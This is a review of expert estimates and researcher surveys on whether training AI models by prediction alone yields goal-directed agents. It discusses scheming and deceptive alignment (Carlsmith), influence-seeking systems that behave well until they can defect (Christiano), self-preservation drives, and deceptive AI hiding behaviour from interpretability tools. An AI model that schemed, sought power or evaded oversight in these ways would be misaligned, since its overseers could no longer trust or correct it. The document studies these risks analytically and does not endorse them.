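David Krueger gave the most direct answer. In 2020, someone on the Alignment Forum asked what could go wrong if people had a much larger successor to GPT-3 write AI safety research for them. Krueger replied that the most obvious risk was that the model would contain a superintelligent agent that understood its own situation. Such an agent could often choose whether to argue for or against a claim, and might persuade people to do something that set it free. He did not think this very likely for the next few versions of GPT, or possibly ever, because their training was supervised and gave a model no reason to look beyond the current prediction.

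A model could satisfy reading A without being superintelligent or understanding its situation, so Krueger's estimate for A might have been higher. He also returned to the argument that hard tasks tend to produce mesa-optimizers. He was very unsure how much weight this argument deserved, but he didn't think its weight depended much on the task or the learning method. If he was right about that, the argument applies to prediction about as well as to anything else, and the short-sightedness of the training is less reassuring.

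Krueger was more reluctant to judge his own convergent rationality thesis, the idea that AI systems become more agent-like as they become more capable. In replies to comments, he wrote that the thesis wasn't yet specific enough to agree or disagree with. He thought it probably combined several claims that nobody had separated. He also objected to a summary saying that capable systems "must" become rational, and preferred to say that unlimited growth in capability drives unlimited growth in rationality.

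In the 2020 discussion, a participant named Ofer wrote that if avoiding a dangerous goal means hitting a narrow target, then dangerous machinery is very likely to arise somewhere in a sufficiently large network at some point in its training. He said only that the target *may* be narrow, so his overall estimate was not necessarily much higher than Krueger's. Someone who saw a 10% chance that the target is narrow, and a 90% chance of dangerous machinery if it is, would get 9% from this route, which Krueger could also have called not very likely.

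Another forum author considered one version of A, in which a larger GPT deliberately makes people more predictable to improve its later predictions. The author thought this was probably wrong, because several different training objectives would produce much the same model, so none is a reliable guide to what the model would do in unfamiliar situations. This is a good reason not to assume that a predictor has accuracy as a goal, but it leaves open whether the predictor has some other goal.

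Evan Hubinger doesn't seem to have published a probability for deceptive alignment in pure predictors. Hubinger and colleagues list several things that a pretrained model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator that picks which human to imitate, an agent that pursues something like good grammar, and an agent that tries to minimise its prediction error. To estimate the probability that large-scale supervised learning produces agents that act on the world, someone would have to assign a probability to each possibility on such a list and add up those for agents with goals about the outside world, leaving out any agent that cared only about the grammar of the current sentence.

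Hubinger and colleagues call predictive models the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, but they don't give a probability. (Inner alignment means making sure that what a trained model aims at matches what it was supposed to learn.) Their ranking only compares this problem with other very hard ones, so it may still be hard.

The other verbal estimates are also for claims narrower or broader than A: Cohen and Hutter say "probably" about human extinction, and Christiano says "possibly but not probably" about one route to a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues believe that developers can design a capable predictor without agency, which is compatible with either a high or a low probability that ordinary pretraining produces an agent.

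In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes beliefs he has since changed. He held them after finishing a training programme in alignment research, and shared them with an audience of people new to the field. He thought that reinforcement learning was what made language models potentially dangerous. A plain language model, in his view, was only a simulator and so unlikely to become a misaligned agent. He also thought that a small amount of further training would leave it close enough to a simulator to be safe, so people could use such models to build superhuman helpers.

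Gillen now thinks this was wrong. He blames ideas circulating at the time and his own attempt to infer too much from whatever technology was performing best. His old view was a strategy with several parts, so his change of mind is not necessarily a move towards A. The strategy would also fail if plain language models never formed goals but a superhuman helper needed much more than a small amount of further training.

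### Estimates that assume scaffolding or further training

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner describes some of the classic arguments about AI risk as vague and resting on hidden analogies with evolution. He also doubts that pretraining gives models coherent goals, and expects people to make agents by adding scaffolding. In an online exchange after the release of GPT-4, he gave a probability of at least 50% that the most advanced systems would be a natural outgrowth of language models with some scaffolding around them.

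Turner's figure covers both reading B, where a predictor acts as an agent because of the software around it, and reading C, since a "natural outgrowth" could include reinforcement learning. Many of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) pictured the first human-level AI similarly. Turner's figure is an estimate of what such systems will look like, and the other half of the probability is not the chance that predictors will become agents by themselves.

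Michael Cohen's post *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* puts the existential risk from AI above 35%, mostly because of agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the real world. Cohen considered several ways in which humanity might survive. For example, laws might prevent anyone from building such agents, or every advanced system might break at least one of the assumptions in his earlier paper about them. He added up the probabilities as if no two of these could happen together, which makes survival look as likely as possible. If one path had a 30% chance and another 20%, and there was a 10% chance of both, the true total would be 40%, not 50%. He was still left with a risk above 35%. This estimate is compatible with his belief that imitators of people are probably safe, because an imitator is a different kind of system, and building one instead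 of a long-term planner would be a way to avoid the danger.

AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers which goals Agent-3, an advanced agent in the AI 2027 scenario, would have after a great deal of reinforcement learning. The forecasters describe themselves as extremely uncertain, but find it helpful to make themselves guess. They think the agent might weigh several goals in every decision, or that its goals might depend on the circumstances. They also observe that current AI systems seem to absorb some goals from their training data, so some of the goals they expect in Agent-3 could come from imitation. But a goal that appears only in some circumstances could be hard to distinguish from a persona elicited by the prompt, and the forecast is about a system that has already had training beyond supervised learning.

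Some people have given low estimates for reading C because they doubted that the method would work. A machine learning researcher commenting on the EA Forum estimated a roughly zero chance that training with human feedback on many kinds of task would lead to AI able to automate science. Developers have since built capable agents by broadly similar methods. The commenter was judging ability, though, and might have thought that a system able to automate science would very likely have goals.

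### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put numbers on an argument of this kind covers every method of building agents. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a probability for each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

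1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with severe effects, such as more than $1 trillion in damage: 65%.
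5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The definitions in premise 1 come close to describing a world-affecting agent. A system has agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent reasonably accurately what it could achieve by gaining power over people. It has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. A system that plans how to get an email answered, but doesn't model what power over people would let it achieve, would be an agent without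 meeting Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness.

None of the six numbers is a probability for reading A. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that plan, partly because planning might appear as a by-product when they train a sophisticated system for something else, such as predicting text. He also cites the usefulness of such systems and the techniques available. He gives no separate probability that planning will appear as a by-product.

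His 65% does limit the probability of one strong version of A, in which prediction alone produces a system with all three properties by 2070. That outcome would mean it was possible to build such a system, so nobody who accepts 65% for premise 1 can consistently give the outcome more than 65%. They could give it 60%, or zero if they thought that all such systems would come from reinforcement learning. The 65% doesn't limit the probability of a weaker predictor with a goal of its own.

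Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs* (2023) addresses deceptive alignment more directly. He defines scheming as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He gives about a 25% chance that ordinary methods will produce schemers if developers use them to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. He is concerned mainly because a very wide range of goals would give a system a motive to scheme, so training might easily arrive at one of them. His reasons for doubt include that scheming might not be a good way for a system to gain power and that training might work against the extra reasoning scheming requires.

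Reading A is largely about whether prediction can satisfy that condition. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance that prediction alone produces a sufficiently sophisticated, goal-directed model. If they also accept Carlsmith's 25%, they get a 1% chance of a scheming predictor. But they might reasonably use a figure below 25%, because plans about the future are more useful to a system trained to achieve results than to one trained on a fixed dataset.

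The table groups the main estimates by the reading they bear on.

| Reading | Source | Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Krueger, 2020 | A larger GPT contains a superintelligent agent that understands its situation | Not very likely soon, or possibly ever |
| A | Hubinger and colleagues | Predictive models are easier to align internally than other kinds | The easiest such problem they know of |
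| A, in part | Cohen and Hutter | An advanced imitator of people would not cause extinction | Probably true |
| B or C | Turner | The most advanced systems are outgrowths of language models with scaffolding | At least 50% |
| Mainly C | Carlsmith, *Scheming AIs* | Ordinary training produces schemers, if it produces sophisticated, goal-directed systems | About 25% |
| Any route | Carlsmith | Systems with all three properties become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
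| Any route | Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| Long-term planners | *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Over 35% |

### Where the disagreement is real

Most of these estimates are compatible. One person could consistently give 2% for A, 60% for Turner's picture of scaffolded language models and 40% for catastrophe.

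In a forum discussion called *AI misalignment risk from GPT-like systems*, the original poster thought that scaling up models like GPT might well lead to human-level intelligence, but saw no risk of misalignment in such a model because nothing in its training rewards it for manipulating anybody. One reply argued that the most serious dangers would come from larger systems that people build around a language model, not from a malevolent agent that forms inside one by itself. That is compatible with the original poster's view of the model.

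Another participant compared a large predictor to an extreme method actor. To predict difficult text, the model might have to run something that really reasons like an agent, and that agent might then place words in its output to keep itself going. Someone replied that a genuine agent persisting across prompts didn't seem incredibly unlikely. Here the participants do disagree about A, because they are considering the same model with the same training, and only some of them see a possible agent in it. A third participant complained that whenever anyone describes an intelligent system that isn't trying to optimise the world, somebody answers that it would do its job better if it were.

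Turner also disagrees with supporters of deceptive alignment on substance. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggested that a simple way for a network to do well in training is to learn one unified goal and general machinery for achieving it. Turner argues that, if so, large networks trained on a wide range of tasks should already show unified goals, even if they are far from AGI. He thinks they don't, and counts this against the theory. He also thinks a theory that predicts nothing unusual until a disaster should lose credibility relative to one that makes sharper predictions now and gets them right.

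In the same exchange, another participant compared Turner's reasoning to judging a theory of Go by how well its author plays chess. On this view, the older worries about alignment concerned what happens after AGI arrives, so a poor prediction about earlier systems is hardly evidence against them, and people should judge the arguments on their merits. Gillen said his own mistake was trying too hard to learn from the best systems of the day, which fits this view. Someone who agrees with Turner should lower their probability for A a little each time a larger predictor shows no sign of having its own goal, while someone who accepts the comparison with Go would barely change it.

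## Surveys of AI safety researchers

The individual estimates come from people who chose to publish them. In a survey, a group of people answer the same questions, so the results can show how common a view is and how much opinions vary. Most surveys of AI safety researchers cover how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or what kind of catastrophe it would be. A few include questions about imitation, pretraining or what the first human-level AI will consist of, and these are more informative about how AI agents arise.

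### Which catastrophe, if there is one

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) examined which accounts of an AI disaster researchers found most plausible. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to 135 people, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five people replied.

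Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparable permanent loss. They then gave a probability for each of these scenarios, and for a sixth option that covered everything else:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking: several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and people die out or lose all influence over the future.
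- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- War: developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans that would not otherwise have happened.
- Misuse: somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in such a war.

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios, most of which had never been made public.

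Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar across scenarios. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Few respondents felt sure of their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

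The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI systems taking control of the future. The median respondent gave them 50% in total, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. This can happen because respondents favoured different scenarios. If three respondents each gave 50% to a different scenario and nothing to the other two, each scenario's median would be zero, but the median total would be 50%. The rest of the probability went to war, misuse and "other", and neither war nor misuse requires an AI with goals of its own.

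### The influence-seeking scenario

The influence-seeking scenario comes closest to the question of whether training can produce an agent by accident. Clarke and colleagues took it from the second half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which runs roughly as follows:

1. Training tries out an enormous number of ways for a model to behave, and keeps and refines those that score well.
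2. Once models understand the world well enough, some of the behaviour that training comes across will be aimed at gaining influence.
3. Such behaviour scores well, because doing what developers reward is a good way to obtain influence.
4. Developers then find it hard to remove. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence.
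5. The systems make themselves useful to companies and governments, and mostly behave well while people could still recover from a widespread failure.
6. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off failures that spread from one automated system to another. When people can no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems have no further reason to cooperate.

Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

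Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would come across influence-seeking behaviour. One reason to expect it is the one Carlsmith gives for scheming, that many different goals would lead to it. But training gradually changes models that already do well, so a model might be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Christiano replies that the model will become that sophisticated eventually. If its idea of the goal is still imperfect by then, a little more influence-seeking would raise its score as much as a slightly better idea of the goal. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

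In a predictor, this would be deceptive alignment, so Cohen and Hutter's objections would apply. But Christiano's argument isn't specifically about prediction. He says it doesn't depend on the details of machine learning and would hold even if the trial and error consisted of engineers adjusting an automated company. A respondent could therefore have given the scenario a high probability while expecting every influence-seeking system to come from reinforcement learning (reading C).

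The survey's figure is also conditional on AI causing a catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of that, and gives the influence-seeking scenario 12.5% if it happens. Their overall probability for the scenario is 0.2 × 0.125, or 2.5%. They must then give at least a 2.5% chance that influence-seeking systems will arise by some route, and they may give a much higher one, since such systems could arise without causing a catastrophe. But they could still think there is no chance that prediction alone produces such a system.

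### How likely a catastrophe is

Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked how likely the existential catastrophe was that Clarke and colleagues had taken as given. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, Open Philanthropy and a research centre at Berkeley, or who had recently left OpenAI. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports the answers of the 44 who replied.

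Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The cause was too little technical research on AI safety in the first question and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%.

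Bensinger published the raw answers without names, along with each respondent's type of work. The 26 who ticked only technical safety research had medians of 22.5% and 35% on the two questions. The ten who ticked only governance or strategy had medians of 12% and 16.5%. This may reflect a real difference, but ten people is a small sample. If the strategy researcher who answered 15% to the second question had answered 50%, that group's median would have risen from 16.5% to 34%. The answers differed more by employer. All five people who listed MIRI as their affiliation answered 66% or more to the second question, and all six who listed OpenAI answered 30% or less.

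Neither question mentioned how the AI was trained or whether it had goals, and the comments show that respondents had very different futures in mind. One person who answered 50% to both questions imagined AI that cheaply emulates clever people and acts like a human obsessed with mathematics rather than something built to optimise a function. The dangers they listed were that individuals might use it to do harm early on, and that later inventions, such as a drug that makes everyone happy, might leave humanity content with very little. Their estimate of catastrophe was high, but the AI they described resembles a successful imitator, and the estimate gives no reason to think they expected it to develop goals of its own.

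Another respondent answered 50% to the second question but said a narrower reading would lower this to about 15%. The broader reading could include futures in which the main problem is a lack of ability because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. A third respondent, who answered 73% and 70%, said the first figure was higher because some of the risk came from problems, other than misalignment, that technical research could solve.

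### What might be inside an imitator

The survey item closest to reading A comes from a much smaller group, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team. In 2022 they rated 43 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster. One was that imitating human text can be powerful enough only if it produces "an inner non-imitative intelligence". *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) lists this among the arguments that divided the team most. One member mostly agreed but found it misleading, because typical safety plans don't assume that the AI is only imitating human thought. Another said it depended a lot on the definitions.

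Even a unanimous answer would have been hard to turn into a probability for A, because the statement is only about what must be true if imitation is powerful enough. People who agree with it can still disagree about A. Someone who expects language models to become extremely powerful would conclude that they will contain another intelligence, while someone who is sure that they only imitate would conclude that they will never be powerful enough. The inner intelligence might also only work out what people would write, as the planning parts in Cohen and Hutter's replies do, and so have no goals about the outside world.

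The team mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's argument about inner misalignment, which holds that training a model on a simple, exact objective doesn't make the model aim at that objective, so a predictor needn't aim at accuracy. One member accepted the weaker claim that training doesn't automatically produce inner alignment, but thought the argument as stated was more false than true, because training on most objectives does push a model's internal optimisation towards them.

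The team also listed the questions that seemed to underlie its disagreements. One was whether consequentialism, or choosing actions for their results, is a "powerful attractor" that AI systems will tend towards even if developers try to avoid it. This is close to Krueger's convergent rationality thesis. One member disagreed with the view, which they attributed to Yudkowsky, that everything tends towards pure consequentialism. Another thought that developers could avoid building consequentialist systems.

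Nobody on the team gave a percentage for this. The organiser later wrote in a review of the exercise that the best language models of the time seemed surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of ability, and that language models were still among the safest routes to AGI in this respect. That is some evidence against A. Developers had trained many of those models with some reinforcement learning, so if the finished models seemed to do little to steer towards particular results, the predictors they were built from probably did no more.

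The organiser also identified a flaw in the survey's design. Respondents could give each argument only one rating, but they often agreed with an argument as stated and thought it mattered little for the overall risk. Many chose a middle rating as a result. Separate ratings for truth and importance would have helped. The organiser had hoped that other groups would repeat the survey, but none seems to have done so.

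### What the first human-level AI will consist of

Euan McLean's interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* are more informative about readings B and C. Between March 2023 and February 2024, he asked 17 AI safety experts for their best guess at what the first human-level AI would look like. He defined this as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person.

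Seven respondents roughly described a scaled-up version of the language models of the day. They thought it would need some changes to its design and training, better reinforcement learning, and scaffolding to help it make and carry out plans. This combines B and C, and McLean didn't ask how much of the system's agency would come from each. Two of the seven gave this answer partly because they thought people should concentrate on this possibility however likely it was, since researchers can study existing models but not future ones.

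Four others expected something quite different from current models. Adam Gleave said that developers would eventually run out of training data and might then need a system that learns more efficiently. Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. He wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models. These doubts concern whether language models will reach human level, so someone could share them and still think that a less capable predictor might develop goals.

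Two interviewees said that only AI systems with enough agency were worth worrying about, and that a language model by itself was not particularly frightening because it had no long-term goals. This is the clearest statement about A in any of the surveys, but it concerned the models of 2023 and came up during discussion of another topic. McLean warns that the other 15 interviewees did not necessarily disagree, since he didn't raise every topic with everyone. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the sample probably lacked some of the people most likely to expect goals to form inside a predictor.

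In the interviews, the fear of an AI takeover was only loosely connected to the claim that large-scale supervised learning produces agents that act on the world. Seven people accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world. In McLean's summary, that story begins when someone builds a very capable agent, so it doesn't require an agent to arise by accident. Alex Turner thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. She was more worried about a permanent concentration of wealth and power, which she put at around 5%.

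### What researchers think their colleagues believe

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers a larger group, about 125 alignment researchers who responded to posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. They generally thought that existing research was not on track to solve alignment. They were most excited about testing models for dangerous behaviour and studying their internals. Both could help detect a goal inside a predictor, but the researchers may value such tests even if they think such a goal is unlikely.

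The survey asked respondents to rate their agreement with a series of statements, and then to rate how far they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured, but they wrongly predicted that most colleagues expected AGI within five years and that the community would see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible.

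If researchers can be wrong about what their own field thinks on such familiar subjects, their impressions of its views on A deserve caution. Krueger's account of who accepted the convergent rationality thesis was such an impression, and nobody seems to have checked it with a survey.

### The 2026 polls

Brazilek and her co-organisers ran their 2026 polls for CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), an organisation that tries to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings. The June poll had seven statements. One said that robust alignment requires developers to intervene during pretraining, and several comments on it explain how people interpreted it.

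Paolo Bova leaned towards agreement because there was good evidence that the values in the training data matter a lot for current systems. He still found it plausible that later training could be enough if the pretraining was fairly neutral. Michael Dickens called it the wrong question because he expected no current approach to work. Max Clarke thought that robust alignment should work with or without today's kind of pretraining, and an organiser replied that this should count as strong disagreement. Of the three, only Bova considered what pretraining puts into a model, and he had in mind values copied from the data. He didn't suggest that a goal would arise independently of what people had written.

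Brazilek and colleagues worded another of the seven statements as "partially aligned transformative AIs are likely to be stable under reflection". The organisers explained in the comments that an AI which shared 70% of human values in 2030 would count as stable if it still had the same values in 3030. This assumes that the AI has values, and leaves open which stage of training they came from.

CaML's report on the July poll lists 14 panel members, although CaML had announced 15 on LessWrong. The panel members privately rated 14 statements on an 11-point scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). Forum readers then cast 1,444 votes on those statements and one additional statement, an average of about 96 votes per statement.

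One statement was that AI systems that deceive people on purpose would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to inspect a model's internal workings. Among forum readers, 84% agreed. The panel was divided, with an average of only +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. The answers concern what a deceptive AI could do if one existed, so they don't help to estimate how likely training is to produce one. If most of the forum readers are right, a clean inspection would be less reassuring, because the internal checks that Hubinger and colleagues hope for could fail on deceptive systems, where they matter most.

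One panel member thought deceptive systems could hide in this way only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave an AI a lot of influence over training, for example by letting it train its successor. Ordinary pretraining involves neither, since it doesn't reward a model for looking harmless to an inspection tool. On this view, an agent that formed inside a pure predictor would be easier to find than one that formed during later training.

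The panel may not represent alignment researchers well. Howie Lempel, commenting on CaML's report, counted about five members who mainly worked on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more with a strong focus on suffering. CaML agreed that this was a fair point. The panel and the readers differed most over whether extra work on preventing astronomical-scale suffering was more important than extra work on existential risk. The panel leaned towards yes (+1.2) and the readers towards no (−1.2). In its commentary on the results, CaML does not discuss the statement closest to A, which was about models that role-play a misaligned AI.

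### From catastrophe back to agents

On readings B and C, the surveys support the modest conclusion that a substantial share of the safety researchers McLean interviewed expected the first human-level AI to be an agent made from a language model with both scaffolding and reinforcement learning. On reading A, the evidence comes from a team of eight people, who were divided when they rated a conditional statement, and from two interviewees who thought language models lacked long-term goals. This is too little to show whether most safety researchers consider A likely or unlikely.

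It might seem possible to fill the gap with the better-known figures for catastrophe, on the assumption that people who fear a disaster must expect predictors to become agents. The arithmetic doesn't allow this. If D stands for an AI catastrophe, then

P(D) = P(A) × P(D if A) + P(not A) × P(D if not A).

A survey like Bensinger's gives only the number on the left and leaves three numbers on the right unknown. Here are three imaginary people who would all have given the survey's median answer of 30% to the second question.

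| | P(A) | P(D if A) | P(D if not A) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0% | any value | 30% | 30% |
| Second person | 10% | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Third person | 60% | 40% | 15% | 30% |

The first person expects all the danger to come from other sources, such as agents that companies build with reinforcement learning. The third thinks predictors will probably develop goals, but that most of these goals will be harmless or easy to contain. Their survey answers would not distinguish them.

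Knowing P(D if A) as well would narrow the range. The first term on the right can't be larger than the total, so P(A) can't be more than P(D) divided by P(D if A). One of Bensinger's respondents answered 2% to the second question. If that person also thought A would lead to such a catastrophe at least half the time, they couldn't consistently give A more than 4%. A high answer sets no such limit, so someone who answered 98% could give A any probability from zero to nearly one, depending on how dangerous they thought the other routes were.

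## Surveys of the wider AI research community

Most people who publish AI research don't work on safety. Surveys of this wider group can have thousands of respondents, compared with dozens for surveys of safety researchers. No published survey of the wider group seems to include a question about training by prediction alone, so none gives a probability for reading A. But several include related questions, such as whether AI will have its own goals, whether it will seek power, and whether enlarging today's models will lead to general intelligence.

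### Reasons for expecting a tool

In March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented them with standard arguments for existential risk from AI, and asked for their views. Severin Field used 42 of these interviews to prepare a survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field had a language model extract the main objections and counterarguments, then turned the nine leading ones into statements that people could agree or disagree with.

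One objection was that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. Others were that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, that general AI is too far away to worry about, and that existing methods can't produce it. Only the first is a reason to doubt that AI will have goals. Someone who thinks people can always turn AI off may still expect it to have goals.

In a written comment, one of Field's respondents argued that intelligence and autonomy are independent, and that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. This resembles Bengio and colleagues' view that a system can plan well without having goals. But the comment was about current models and doesn't rule out goals in larger ones. Another respondent thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

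### Tools and agents

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again. The table gives results from before the reading, with each group's average rating.

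| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce general AI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
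| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The second statement is the closest to reading A. "Spontaneously" seems to exclude drives that developers added on purpose, but it doesn't exclude drives that appear during reinforcement learning. People should therefore agree with the statement whether they expect self-preservation in pure predictors or only in systems trained with reinforcement learning. The 51% who agreed probably include most of the respondents who think A is likely, but there is no way to tell how many of the 51% think so.

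These first two statements also seem to be the only ones about AI's own goals that both safety researchers and other AI researchers have rated in the same survey. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them gave ratings. If one of the seven had rated the statement about emerging drives three points lower, their average would have been 3.29, slightly below the academics'. Their lower average on the statement about tools is almost as sensitive to individual ratings.

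The gaps on the off switch and on catastrophic risk are much wider, and no single respondent could account for them. If a larger sample showed the same pattern, it would mean the two groups disagree more about whether people could control an AI that developed drives than about whether AI will develop them. But most of these safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so they may not be typical of their field.

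Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to form two clusters. In the "AI as a controllable tool" cluster, people who expected AI to have no goals also tended to think that they could turn it off and that others overstated the risks. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected AI to have self-preservation drives tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

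Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents could have held a mix of the two views. For example, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge. At least a quarter therefore agreed that researchers should be concerned without expecting such drives.

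Respondents also rated their familiarity with several AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, an AI system whose goal is to win chess tournaments and one whose goal is to sell insurance would both do better if they kept running and had more money. 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew it, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

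Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already expect AI to become an agent have more reason to read about what agents would do. The reading passages changed respondents' opinions little, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test of what deeper familiarity would do. Instrumental convergence can't show that a predictor would acquire a goal, because it only concerns what a system would pursue once it had one.

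### Unexpected methods and the pursuit of power

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a much larger survey, which included questions about how future AI systems will behave. The survey, run in October 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It was the third in a series from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. About 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits.

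Respondents most often expected AI systems to find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which 82% considered likely or very likely. A system can do this without having goals of its own. For example, if a shop owner tells an AI agent to reduce complaints, it might hide the complaints form, which is an unexpected way to achieve the owner's goal. Sixty-nine percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would frequently behave in surprising ways, which doesn't require a goal. A predictor that invents a court case can surprise the lawyer who asked for a real one.

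Another trait was sometimes deceiving people to achieve a goal when no human had intended the deception. The median respondent gave this at least an "even chance" (roughly 40% to 60%). Here too, the goal could have come from a user, and only the deception from the system itself.

"Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". As with Carlsmith's first premise, a low answer limits the probability that a pure predictor seeks power in 2043, which is one strong version of A, but not the probability that it has a more modest goal.

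High answers are much weaker evidence about A. The question was about "at least some" advanced systems, so a single agent trained by reinforcement learning would make each statement true. Even power-seeking could come from instructions, for instance if a government used an AI agent to weaken its rivals.

Other questions in the survey were worded as if people give AI its goals. Respondents rated their concern about a scenario in which a powerful system causes a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right". Another question presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who considered it, 54% said that it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. This shows substantial concern about misaligned goals, but someone could share that concern while believing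 that AI never has a goal unless people supply one.

The questions about traits were new in 2023, so there are no earlier answers for comparison. AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published a later edition of the survey. The journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025, covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The answers therefore show what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and opinions may have changed as agents have become common.

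### Whether scaling leads to general intelligence

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 of its members for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This result doesn't show that most researchers reject the claim that large-scale supervised learning produces agents, because general intelligence concerns what a system can do, while agency depends on what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

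A researcher's view on whether general intelligence is likely doesn't determine their view on A. One who expects larger models to match human experts at every mental task, but only ever to predict text, would call general intelligence likely and A false. Another might think general intelligence unlikely but A true, because they expect that larger models will never learn to run a company but will start steering conversations towards some aim of their own.

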